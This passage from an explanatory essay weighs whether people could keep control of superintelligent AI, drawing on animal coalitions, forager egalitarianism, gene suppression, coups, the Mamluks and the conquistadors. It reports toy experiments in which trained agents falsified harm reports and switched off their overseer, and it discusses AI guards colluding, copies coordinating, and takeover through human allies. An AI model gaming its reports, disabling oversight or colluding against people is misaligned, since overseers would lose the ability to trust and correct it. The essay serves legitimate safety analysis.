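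The failures Balogh reports are relevant to Hinton's claim that a caring AI would keep its care. In one test, three trained children learned a new task designed to blur the difference between harmless and harmful speech. Without protection, one then permitted 18 harmful choices, and the other two blocked every possible action in some situations. Learning the new task had damaged what they knew, without any of them deciding to stop caring. Balogh has no general result on whether a child that could remove its care would choose to keep it.

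Another test let the child falsify reports of harm. A child that had learned from the reports did so on almost every step. Reported harm fell to zero, while actual harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. A child that judged by the person's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. Developers of real systems mostly have reports, such as users' ratings, and rarely know fully how people are faring.

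The child could also switch its mother off, and did so when the thanks it got for helping were less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task. With thanks of 3, for example, it switched her off if the task's reward was more than about 3.7. The child's care for thirsty strangers didn't extend to its mother, who is the overseer in Balogh's world, the role people would have with AI.

The world in the tests is small enough for Balogh to list every harm in advance and check every situation. The child's reward grows during the tests, but its intelligence doesn't. The results therefore give stronger evidence about what learned care has to survive than about whether it would survive in a superintelligence.

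### What people would give up

Even if developers overcame all this and built an AI that cared for people as a good mother does, people would be looked after but not in control. Hinton means his remark that you can't fire your mother as a recommendation, but it also implies that people couldn't remove the AI if it was wrong about what was good for them. They could object, as an infant cries, and the AI would take that into account, but the AI would still decide.

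Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, rejected the proposal for this reason. She wants "human-centred AI" that preserves human dignity and agency, Boran reports. On a panel with Hinton in August 2026, she described AI as a powerful tool that does harm in the wrong hands, according to Egan. Li is right that people could lose their dignity and agency, but Hinton's argument is about systems with plans of their own, which tools do not have. In her reply, she does not explain how people could keep their dignity and agency if such systems were much cleverer than they are.

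People could lose more than the final say. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, starts from Stuart Russell's fear that people who leave everything to machines will become like passengers on a cruise ship and forget how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they could also lose the ability to care about anything, because caring takes practice. People have to notice what matters, put it into words, commit themselves without guarantees and keep promises to one another, and an AI that removed every difficulty would remove the occasions for doing so. Rousse proposes an AI that would, for example, help someone work out what she wants to say instead of writing it for her.

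Hinton's best answer is that a good mother does something similar. She lets a toddler struggle with his shoelaces even though she could tie them in seconds. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, whose work Rousse draws on, thinks good caregivers support a child's growing ability to make his own choices and don't aim for a fixed result. Hinton's slide about human potential is consistent with this view. Gopnik also suggests that AI researchers should learn from people who raise children.

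But a toddler grows up, learns what his mother knows and eventually makes his own decisions, and perhaps some of hers. People would not catch up with a superintelligence, so it would always face the problem of Conitzer's ants and have to work out what people would want if they understood what it understands. Good carers also override what someone wants now for his own good, as the writer Brian Christian points out in an essay that Rousse discusses. They shape what he will want later, too. Parents do this when they teach a child to like vegetables or music, and people seldom object, because the child will one day be able to judge the result as an equal. A superintelligence could make people content with almost anything, and they might never be able to tell whether it should have.

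A caring AI might well decide that people are happier running their own affairs, and let them make many decisions, such as whom to elect, what career to pursue and whether to climb a dangerous mountain. But people would have these freedoms only with the AI's permission, which it could withdraw.

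## Coalitions of weaker individuals against stronger ones

People who don't want to depend on an AI's permission may hope that their numbers will protect them. Weaker animals and people sometimes defeat a stronger individual by acting together, and a simple model of battle helps explain when this works.

### Strength in numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battles in which every fighter can shoot at any enemy. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers on each side, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the quality of their fighters, meaning how fast each one puts enemies out of action. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many enemies it faces and how good they are:

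$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = -q_2N_2 \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = -q_1N_1$$

It follows that $q_1N_1^2 - q_2N_2^2$ stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger $qN^2$ wins, a result known as Lanchester's square law. The number of fighters is squared because a larger side does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more fighters.

One fighter of quality 81 has a strength of 81. Ten fighters of quality 1 have a strength of $10^2 = 100$ and beat him, but eight have only $8^2 = 64$ and lose, so the strong fighter can save himself by bribing or frightening two of the ten. Even if all ten fight, only $\sqrt{100-81}$, or about four, survive, so each of them would rather let the others go first. Twenty fighters would lose only about two, compared with about six of the ten.

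The most important assumption is that all ten can act at once. If they have to come through a narrow doorway one at a time, a side's strength is just quality times number, so it takes more than 81 of them to win. The model also assumes that nobody runs away, that quality stays fixed, and that the strong fighter doesn't attack the others separately before they agree to fight him.

### Female bonobos

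Male bonobos are larger than females, and in most social mammals males dominate. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) combined 30 community-years of observations from six wild communities in the Congo. Females won 61 per cent of 1,786 one-on-one conflicts with males. Their share varied from 18 per cent in one community in 2016 to 100 per cent in another in 1998.

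The researchers tested three explanations for female power over males, and the data supported only the explanation that females gain power by attacking males together. Males were the targets in 85 per cent of female coalitions, and females won more conflicts and ranked higher in the communities and years in which they formed coalitions more often. The data did not fit the explanation that males fight each other more in communities with many males, and that the frequent losers drop below some of the females in rank. They also did not fit the explanation that males gain less from aggression when several females show signs of fertility at once, because no male can guard them all.

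That result comes from a smaller set of five communities and 15 community-years, and it was weaker in some versions of the statistical analysis. It is also a correlation, so while coalitions may give females power, females who already have power may also find it easier to form coalitions.

If coalitions are the reason males give way to females, they seem to work largely as a threat. In one community, females attacked together only about once every 125 days. The researchers saw 57 female coalitions attack males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, and at most two of the attacks caused injuries. Some males stayed away from their community for days or weeks after an attack. A male who gives way to a lone female may therefore be avoiding a later fight with her allies.

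Female bonobos usually leave the community they were born in, so these allies are mostly unrelated. This is encouraging for people, who would have to cooperate with strangers. But male bonobos are only somewhat stronger than the females. Under the square law, if a male were twice as good a fighter as a female, two females would beat him (4 against 2). The males also have no obvious advantage in intelligence that would help them break up a coalition.

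### Foragers who hold down their leaders

Many small human societies have no powerful chiefs. Anthropologists used to explain this mostly by circumstances. For example, nomads can't carry much property, so none of them gets rich enough to rule the others. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) argued that the followers in these societies deliberately dominate their leaders. Boehm pointed out that egalitarian societies include settled farmers and herders as well as nomads, so no single set of circumstances explains them all.

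Boehm searched anthropologists' accounts and found about fifty societies in which people deliberately restrained their leaders. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists the methods recorded in such accounts: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination. For example, people may laugh at a man who gives too many orders, and then move camp without him.

P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces Boehm's examples of killing. The !Kung of southern Africa might execute "extremely aggressive men". The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of East Africa, one man could kill another by stealth at little risk to himself, so he didn't need a coalition. Boehm adds that a whole community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Where clans feud,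 a man's relatives may avenge his killing, but his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

Boehm was looking for societies that practised such restraint, so his survey shows that it exists in many places, but not how common it is or how often it fails. Intentions are also hard to establish. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they took for sorcerers, because the anthropologist Bruce Knauft doubted that the Gebusi were consciously singling out aggressive men. The equality in these societies was mainly among adult men.

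Later critics have questioned what the survey implies about the distant past. Boehm believed that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that recent nomads are a poor guide to that period, when some foragers may have lived in large, settled and unequal groups.

Later history matters more for AI. *Hail Christopher Boehm* quotes Boehm as writing that people began to live increasingly in chiefdoms about five thousand years ago, and that the trend since then has been towards hierarchy, with some successful attempts to reverse it in recent centuries. His remark about bodyguards suggests one reason. A leader who can pay armed men no longer faces the group alone, and an AI that controlled robots or other AIs would have a similar advantage.

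In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham emphasises planning. A man who attacks a bully in anger will probably get hurt, but several men who agree beforehand can wait until the bully is asleep and kill him at almost no risk. Wrangham thinks language made such plots possible. He argues that over many generations these killings removed the most violent men and left humans tamer, much as Belyaev's team bred tamer foxes. The evidence is indirect, since fossils don't show who killed whom or why. Weapons also help a coalition, because a weak man with a spear can kill a strong one, but the bully can be armed too.

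A coalition that got rid of a tyrant could then use its power against anyone else, so other people were freed only if the coalition was willing to leave them alone. Wrangham describes coalitions of men who removed tyrants and went on to make the rules for women and younger men.

The bully in these cases was also no cleverer than the people plotting against him. A more intelligent bully could overhear them, work out who was wavering and make that person an offer. People plotting against a superintelligence might have to do it without phones or computers, and they would need to know that the AI hadn't sent any of the messages urging them to wait.

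### The parliament of genes

Genes can suppress a cheat without intelligence or planning. Biologists say a gene has an interest in whatever leaves more copies of it. The genes in one body mostly share an interest in that body having many healthy offspring. A parent normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half of its offspring, so neither version gains at the other's expense.

Some genes spread at the expense of the other genes in the same body. In certain fruit flies, a gene on a male's X chromosome kills the sperm that carry his Y chromosome, so most of his offspring are daughters who inherit that gene. The male produces less sperm, and once females outnumber males in the population, most of his other genes would spread more if he had more sons. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that these other genes, which he called a "parliament of genes", all benefit from suppressing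 such a gene and will usually succeed because they far outnumber it.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this argument with mathematical models. Suppose that a parent with one copy of the cheat passes it to a fraction $(1+t)/2$ of its offspring instead of half, and that the parent has a fraction $c$ fewer offspring because of the cheat. A suppressor gene, which stops the cheat from working, costs the parent a fraction $s$ of its offspring. The cheat spreads at first if

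$$t(1-c) > c$$

and the suppressor then spreads if

$$s < c$$

With $t = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the left side of the first inequality is 0.4, so the cheat spreads. If $s$ is 0.05, the suppressor then spreads and the cheat eventually disappears. If the cheat did less harm, with $c$ at 0.03, suppressing it wouldn't be worthwhile and it would survive. But selection tends to favour versions of a small cheat that gain more by doing more harm, until suppression becomes worthwhile.

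New cheats keep appearing, so Scott and West also calculated how much harm they do on average. Let $\theta$ be the share of genes that would gain from a particular kind of cheating, and $k$ the strength of each cheat. If cheats and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and both spread quickly once they have arisen, the average distortion is about

$$\frac{k\,\theta}{1-\theta}$$

In human females, about 4 per cent of genes would gain from a shift towards daughters, so the average distortion would be about 4 per cent of $k$. Doubling the total number of genes would make no difference, because the average depends on the share of genes on each side. But if suppressors arose ten times more slowly, the average would rise to about 42 per cent of $k$.

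The evidence from fruit flies mostly agrees. Scott and West report that, in one species, suppression is stronger in populations where the cheat has a stronger effect. In experiments on two species, flies that carried a cheat evolved suppression. Crosses between species can separate a cheat from its suppressor and reveal a distortion that the suppressor had hidden.

The parliament sometimes fails. According to *Ancient gene drives*, some cheats have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* describes another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, in which an inherited microbe kills males. Naturalists in the 1920s found populations with 20 females for every male, as did later surveys.

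Each of the ten fighters wants someone else to go first, but a suppressor gene can spread even if no other gene acts, because bodies that carry it have more offspring. People could create a similar incentive by richly rewarding any AI that exposes another AI's misbehaviour.

However, the parliament of genes protects only the genes in it. A gene that makes a fox better at catching rabbits also helps nearly all the fox's other genes get passed on, so natural selection doesn't favor suppressing it. Similarly, a coalition of AIs might stop an AI from robbing the other AIs but not from robbing people.

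### An AI Leviathan

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes that AIs form such a coalition with help from people. He calls it a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a state whose members give up power in return for protection. He draws directly on Boehm. If one AI tried to seize power, the others would unite to stop it, as foragers unite against a bully. He wants developers to build ways for AIs with different aims to cooperate openly, and to start early, unlike the internet's designers, who left security until later, so that engineers have been patching it for decades.

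Hendrycks says that a Leviathan works only as long as no agent is stronger than the rest combined. The combined strength of the rest depends on whether they can all act at once. If they can, ten AIs of quality 1 beat one of quality 81, even though their qualities add up to only 10. If they can't, the stronger AI's opponents need qualities that add up to more than 81. Hendrycks worries that power among AIs might become as concentrated as wealth among people, citing eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. He adds that weapons let weak people overcome strong ones, but that a robust AI might have few weaknesses to attack.

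His paper also contains an argument against his proposal. He thinks competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AIs over considerate ones. This pressure would also act on the Leviathan's members. An AI that spends some of its computing time guarding the others has less left for its owner's work, so a company might replace it with one that leaves the guarding to others.

### Would people belong to it?

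A coalition of people alone would outnumber the AIs, at least at first. Under the square law, eight billion people all acting at once would have a strength of $6.4 \times 10^{19}$, so a single AI would need to be that many times better than a person to match them. But people can't all act at once, since most of them are far from any data centre. An AI can also copy itself, and doubling the number of copies has the same effect as making each one four times better, so eight billion copies would need to be only slightly better than people to win.

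If AIs policed other AIs, the gap in ability would be smaller, and a guard about as capable as the AI it watched could follow what that AI was doing. But it would be hard to keep the guards on the side of people. Hendrycks says that helping AIs to cooperate would prove catastrophic if they colluded against humans. He therefore doesn't want the Leviathan to be fully independent of people, and hopes the two will depend on each other, as corals and algae do. The algae get shelter and pass up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make to the coral. But Hendrycks admits that people would have little to offer advanced AIs.

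He suggests designing AIs so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well. He expects AIs under evolutionary pressure to get around this artificial dependence eventually, but thinks it could still help in the short term. An AI that could redesign itself might remove the dependence much sooner.

### Copies and collusion

Suppose five AIs watch a sixth, and each has a one-in-ten chance of joining it in a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is one in 100,000. If they are copies of one model in the same situation, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance is close to one in ten, and five watchers protect people barely more than one would.

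Hendrycks's condition should therefore apply to groups with common aims as well as to single AIs. A thousand copies that want the same thing can act as one agent, even if none of them is strong alone. Scott and West treat whatever the majority of genes favours as the organism's interest. If most AIs came to share an aim that people obstructed, a parliament of AIs could work perfectly and still suppress the people.

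Companies could make collusion less likely by using guards with different training, limiting how they communicate, and rewarding them for reporting a plot. Developers could also send guards fake invitations to collude, so that a guard who received a real one would suspect a test. Constitutions similarly rely on rivalry between branches of government, and in one proposed method of supervision two AIs argue against each other before a judge.

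These measures work best on AIs that can't trust one another. AIs that could read each other's code might make promises that people can't, because each could check that the other was built to keep its word. The openness that Hendrycks wants could therefore help the guards unite against a rogue AI or join it. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different aims would be less dangerous than a single powerful one. That seems right if the aims do differ, but people would need a way to check.

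### Time to notice and agree

A forager who wants to rule his band doesn't become much stronger while the others discuss him, so they can take weeks to decide. People might have less time to decide about an AI. If the fighter of quality 81 improved by 10 per cent a week, he would reach about 108 after three weeks, and the ten could no longer beat him. If he could make one copy of himself, his side's strength would rise at once to 324, and it would take at least 19 ordinary fighters to beat the pair.

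The members of a coalition have to notice the danger, agree that it is real and act together before the AI becomes too powerful for them to stop. Agreement may take longest, because a member who acts alone will probably lose, so nobody wants to move without knowing that the others will. Coup plotters face the same problem. A clever AI could prolong the delay by giving each member a different, plausible explanation of its actions.

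Coalition members can save time by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response. For example, companies could agree to cut off any AI that copies itself to an unauthorised computer, without first debating why it did so. This works only if someone detects the copying, and false alarms would be expensive enough to tempt companies to abandon the rule.

AI guards could respond in seconds, but they would lose most of that speed if people had to approve each response. Letting them act without approval would mean permitting them to use force on their own judgement, and people would then need some way to make them stop.

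## Armies, slave soldiers and conquerors

An army that can defeat a foreign invader can usually also defeat the unarmed government that pays it, so every country with an army has to stop it from using force against its own government and people. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) asked how civilians can have armed forces strong enough to do anything they ask but "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize them to do".

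Armies have more force than civilians and usually know more about war, but soldiers are no cleverer than civilians. Armies can therefore show whether people can control a better-armed party, but they are much less informative about controlling a more intelligent one.

### Why soldiers obey

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that soldiers obey because of professional norms. In his account, officers share expertise, set their own standards for entry and feel responsible for the society they protect. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) explains that Huntington recommended that civilians leave operations and tactics to officers, and that officers in return stay out of politics. If he is right, an army becomes more obedient as it becomes more professional, and civilians who meddle in its work weaken the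 norm that protects them.

Feaver thinks norms are not enough. He treats the army as an agent that knows more than its principal. Both want the country to be safe, but they may disagree about how, and officers may follow their own preference if they expect to go unpunished. The threat of punishment works on them, as on the shop manager, only if they are likely enough to be caught and the penalty is heavy enough. If a defence minister stopped inspecting a highly professional army, Huntington would expect it to keep obeying, perhaps more willingly, while Feaver would expect it to start doing less than it was told to.

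Germany is the hardest case for Huntington's claim that professional officers obey civilians. *The American Civil-Military Relationship*, an essay on military history, points out that Germany's officers were reputed to be the most professional in Europe, yet by 1918 General Erich Ludendorff was practically running the country, and the officer corps later went along with the Nazis. Huntington includes obedience to civilians in his definition of professionalism, so his claim is nearly true by definition.

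Close monitoring also has drawbacks. Blankshain cites Risa Brooks's study of American planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, in which civilians closely controlled the generals but cut short discussions that might have improved the plan. Norms and monitoring can work together. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, uses thirty years of American experience as evidence that norms matter.

An early test of American norms came in March 1783, when officers camped at Newburgh, New York, were angry that Congress had not funded the pensions it had promised them. One faction in Congress encouraged them, hoping the threat of mutiny would win more power for the central government. George Washington walked unexpectedly into the officers' meeting and appealed to their honour. Then he paused to put on his reading glasses, remarking that he had gone nearly blind in his country's service, and the plot collapsed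 almost at once.

Congress could not have forced the officers to obey, but the loyalty of a general they admired saved it. Some members of Congress had already tried to bring the army into politics. People losing a political fight might similarly ask a powerful AI for help without wanting it to take over.

Congress later relied on the military's structure as well as its loyalty. It repeatedly refused to create a general staff like Prussia's, which planned for the whole army under a single chief. Even now, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, may not command troops. This caution sometimes left the country poorly prepared for war. Developers could similarly divide work among AIs so that the system that makes plans can't carry them out, though this would probably reduce performance.

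### How often armies take power

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state apparatus openly and illegally try to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined unevenly.

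Later versions of the data continue the trend. *Coups and regimes* gives 491 coup attempts since 1950, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes up to 2024. If the older figures still stand, there were two or three attempts a year after 2010, compared with seven or eight before.

Coups have become more common again since 2020. Noon Post, using the same database, reports about one successful coup a year in the decade before 2021 and five in 2021. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025. Powell has provisionally added a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and says substantial revisions to the data are coming.

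The total depends on which events are counted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which also includes conspiracies, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but a typical army's chance may be lower, because officers mostly try when they expect to win. The frequency of attempts is more informative. *Coups and regimes* compares the 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years, which gives a rate of about 4 per cent a year. If half succeed, a country with average risk has a 2 per cent chance of a successful coup each year and a 64 per cent chance of at least one in fifty years.

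Coups are much more common in some countries than in others. Bolivia has had 23 coup attempts since 1950, while the United States has had no military coup in two and a half centuries. Civilian control can last for centuries, but in many countries it has lasted less than a generation.

An army can also get its way without a coup. Blankshain quotes the historian Richard Kohn's list of methods: officers can frame the options to favour their own choice, predict nasty consequences, leak information, or carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose. A list of coups would include none of this. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, civilians would keep their formal authority but lose some of their real authority. An AI that advised a government could reduce the government's real authority in the same way.

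### Guessing what the other officers will do

Coup plotters usually command only a small part of the army, so most officers have to decide whether to join them, resist or wait. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed people involved in coup attempts in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that these officers mainly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. Each therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters rush to the radio station because a confident broadcast can persuade each officer that the others have already accepted the coup.

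A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer gains 10 by joining a successful coup and loses 60 by joining a failed one. If he stays out, he loses 30 if the coup succeeds and nothing if it fails. Let $q$ be the chance he gives it of succeeding. He does better to join when

$$10q - 60(1-q) > -30q$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.6. If he thinks the chance is 50 per cent, he stays in his barracks. If a broadcast raises his estimate to 70 per cent, he joins. His colleagues are making the same calculation, so the broadcast can make itself true.

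Generals planning a coup can call meetings and settle matters in advance, whereas lieutenants have to bluff. In Singh's data, coup attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those led by the lowest ranks less than a third. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders.

But a lieutenant can get far by bluffing. In April 1967 Samuel Arthur, a Ghanaian lieutenant with about 120 men, captured the radio station in Accra and announced that the army had taken over, before senior officers arrested him. By contrast, the plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 included the Soviet Union's defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they looked nervous on television and left Boris Yeltsin free to rally opposition, so commanders began to doubt that they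 would win.

Officers' uncertainty about what the others will do helps to keep civilians in power. AIs might be much less uncertain about one another, especially if they were copies of one model, because each could predict the others by working out what it would do itself. They could then all act at once, without a broadcast that would warn anyone.

### A second army to watch the first

Many rulers protect themselves by creating another armed force outside the army's command, such as a presidential guard or militarised police. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin finds that such forces make coups more likely to fail. Their members have their own reasons to resist, which makes it harder for plotters to make their victory look certain.

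Rival forces do less to discourage officers from attempting a coup. De Bruin finds that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, because officers see a threat to their position and may act before the new force is ready. If a rival force fights back, the coup is also more likely to turn into a civil war.

Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself against the army. In 2019 the group helped the army remove him. The group and the army have been at war with each other since April 2023, and Modern Ghana reports that tens of thousands of people have died.

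General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard until 2023, when he overthrew the president he was supposed to protect, blaming him for failing to defeat jihadist insurgents. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou writes that the insurgency then got worse. Tchiani also had trouble controlling his own soldiers. In 2025 soldiers at one garrison mutinied over poor supplies and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Junior officers and frontline soldiers were apparently behind the attempted coup of August 2026.

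McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a serious outside threat can make soldiers more loyal, because if they overthrew their government they would have to beat its enemies on their own. This effect seems to disappear when soldiers blame the government for their losses, as in Niger. Even in McMahon and Slantchev's model, rulers have a problem if the army knows more about the threat than they do, because they can't tell how strong the army needs to be. Developers would be in the same position if they had to ask an AI how much power it needed to defend them against other AIs.

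AI guards could cause the same problems as human ones. A system that learned of plans to install a guard might act before the guard was running. Two powerful AIs that fought each other could also do enormous damage to everyone else, whichever won.

### The Mamluks

Medieval Muslim rulers often distrusted their relatives and tribal allies, so they bought foreign boys and trained them as soldiers who would depend entirely on their master. These soldiers were called *mamluks*, Arabic for "owned". The Abbasid caliphs in Iraq relied heavily on them in the ninth century, but in 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and soldiers removed several of his successors within a decade. Later rulers kept buying mamluks because they made superb cavalry.

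Al-Salih Ayyub, a member of Saladin's family, the Ayyubids, ruled Egypt in the 1240s and feared his relatives. He bought about a thousand boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and housed them on an island in the Nile. They became known as the Bahriyya, from the Arabic for "sea" or "great river". The boys converted to Islam, learned Arabic and trained for years with horse, lance and bow. Then their master freed them, and those who rose to command received the right to collect taxes from a piece of land.

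Two rules limited what mamluks could leave to their children. Islamic law forbids the enslavement of free-born Muslims, so a mamluk's son could not become a mamluk. A mamluk's right to collect taxes also returned to the state when he died.

Historians such as David Ayalon emphasise that mamluks felt loyal to the man who had bought and freed them, and to the comrades they had trained with. They felt much less loyalty to his heirs. Al-Salih's mamluks, for example, killed his son and successor Turanshah in 1250.

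In 1249 Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army, and al-Salih died that November. His widow Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, hid his death with the help of a few senior men, and orders still went out in his name. The Bahriyya helped to defeat the crusaders at Mansura in February 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived later that month to take the throne, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis. Turanshah gave important posts to his own men and threatened his father's followers, and on 2 May a group of the Bahriyya killed him.

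The killers helped Shajar al-Durr become ruler. Aybak, another of al-Salih's mamluks, soon replaced her, with an Ayyubid child beside him as nominal sultan to keep up the appearance of Ayyubid rule. The mamluks then turned on one another. Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered in 1254, and many of the others fled to Syria. In 1260 the mamluk sultan Qutuz defeated the Mongols at Ayn Jalut. On the way home, Baybars, one of the Bahriyya, helped murder him and took his place.

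The mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517. They had taken over their own recruitment. Sultans and commanders who had once been slaves bought boys, trained them and freed them, and these boys became the next commanders. The bar on inheritance worked better for the army than for the throne, which descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held for most of the century before 1382.

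Ruling was still risky, and the 47 sultans who ruled in 267 years reigned for less than six years each on average. Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney found in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013) that rulers in the Islamic world and western Europe had reigns of similar length in the eighth century, but that European kings later stayed in power longer. They suggest that European kings had to bargain with local lords because they needed them to supply soldiers, and that this made rebellion less attractive. Rulers who bought their soldiers abroad could ignore local notables, but had little protection if those soldiers turned on them.

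This is a correlation between two regions that differed in many ways. European kings also increasingly left the throne to their eldest son, which reduced fights over the succession and could explain part of the difference.

### Was it an alignment failure?

The coup of 1250 has obvious similarities to stories about AI takeover. Rulers trained servants to be loyal, handed them more and more of the state's work, and lost power to them in a crisis. Turanshah's threat to get rid of his father's men resembles a plan to shut an AI down, and the mamluks' control of their own recruitment resembles an AI training its successors.

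The comparison is most useful as a warning about testing loyalty. Al-Salih's men seem to have served him well until he died, but he had made them loyal to himself and not to his family. He could not easily have seen the difference from their behavior while he was alive. An AI that learned to please its present overseers might similarly behave perfectly until someone else took over.

However, the mamluks surpassed their masters in fighting and organisation, not in intelligence. Their masters also had a warning, because al-Mutawakkil's murder had already shown that slave soldiers might kill their ruler. The Ayyubids' mistake was closer to that of people who know a technology is dangerous but use it anyway because they fear their rivals more.

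The comparison can also be read more hopefully, because Egypt did well under the mamluks. They stopped the Mongols, drove the crusaders out of the region and made Cairo one of the largest and richest cities in the world. The historian Ibn Khaldun thought they had rescued Islam, though he was hardly neutral, since a mamluk sultan had made him a judge. Egypt's prosperity also did not last throughout their rule, as plague struck in the 1340s and the economy was often in trouble in the fifteenth century.

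Even at its height, Egypt's prosperity under the mamluks is weak evidence of how people would fare under AI. Most Egyptians had controlled neither the Ayyubids nor the mamluks, and the mamluks still needed them to grow food and pay taxes. People who lost control of AI would be more like the Ayyubids, who lost control of their slave soldiers and never regained Egypt. An AI that no longer needed human labour would have less reason than the mamluks had to look after either its former masters or the rest of the population.

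### A few conquerors against many

The mamluks took over a state they already served, but a small group can also take over from outside. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, ports that gave Portugal great power over trade in the Indian Ocean.

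These cases are evidence against the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and knew little about them at first. They also fought among themselves, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him. Ships, steel, horses and guns gave them an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. Experience probably helped too, since the Spanish and Portuguese had spent decades seizing islands and ports and had learned when to threaten, when to make allies and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

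Allies were especially important. Under Lanchester's square law, 500 men fighting 50,000 would each need to be 10,000 times as good as one of their enemies. With 50,000 allies as good as the enemy's soldiers, they would slightly outnumber the enemy and need no advantage. Most of the army that took the Aztec capital was local, as the historian Matthew Restall stresses in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, were fighting their own war with Spanish help. An AI that copied Cortés by working through human allies might therefore look at first like a human faction with unusually good advice.

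Historians disagree about how much disease contributed to the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people, including an Aztec emperor. Disease may also have killed the Inca emperor whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. One argument against giving disease much weight is that the Aztecs would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90 per cent of their people. But a society that loses that many people may lose more than 90 per cent of its power, because there may be nobody left to pass on orders or bring in the harvest.

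A better reply is that Afonso had no such help from disease. But his success was more limited. He took harbours, left the great inland empires standing, and failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the army against Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Anyone who studies only the famous conquerors will overestimate how often such expeditions succeed.

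The same problem affects James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical parallels for the dangers of superintelligence, which he wrote with extensive help from AI. In one case, after rebels captured Beijing in 1644, a Chinese general let a Manchu army through the Great Wall to help defeat them. The Manchus helped defeat the rebels, then kept China for themselves. In another, the British East India Company started as a trading firm and gradually acquired an army, tax revenues and much of India. Both cases are closer to how people might lose control of AI than Cortés's conquest is, because the weaker side let the stronger one in to solve a problem or do business.

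Miller also includes the attempt by OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. The board had the right to dismiss him, but too many people depended on him for the decision to last.

A list of takeovers can't show how often weaker parties fail to defend themselves. In a comment on *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that including successful defences would have made it stronger. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, learned to fight on horseback and held off the Spanish for more than two centuries. Japan avoided conquest in the nineteenth century by quickly adopting Western weapons and industry. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. In each case the defenders had time to adopt what made the other side strong. People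 could copy an AI's weapons, or use other AIs, but they could not give themselves its intelligence.

### What soldiers share with civilians

Armies are better evidence for human control of AI than the animal cases are, because unarmed people in many countries have directed armed ones for generations. But civilians have had advantages over soldiers that neither Huntington's norms nor Feaver's monitoring would give them over AI. Soldiers grow up among civilians, and their parents and children would have to live under whatever government they installed. A colonel who seizes power still needs farmers, doctors and engineers, and he will die within a few decades even if nobody removes him.

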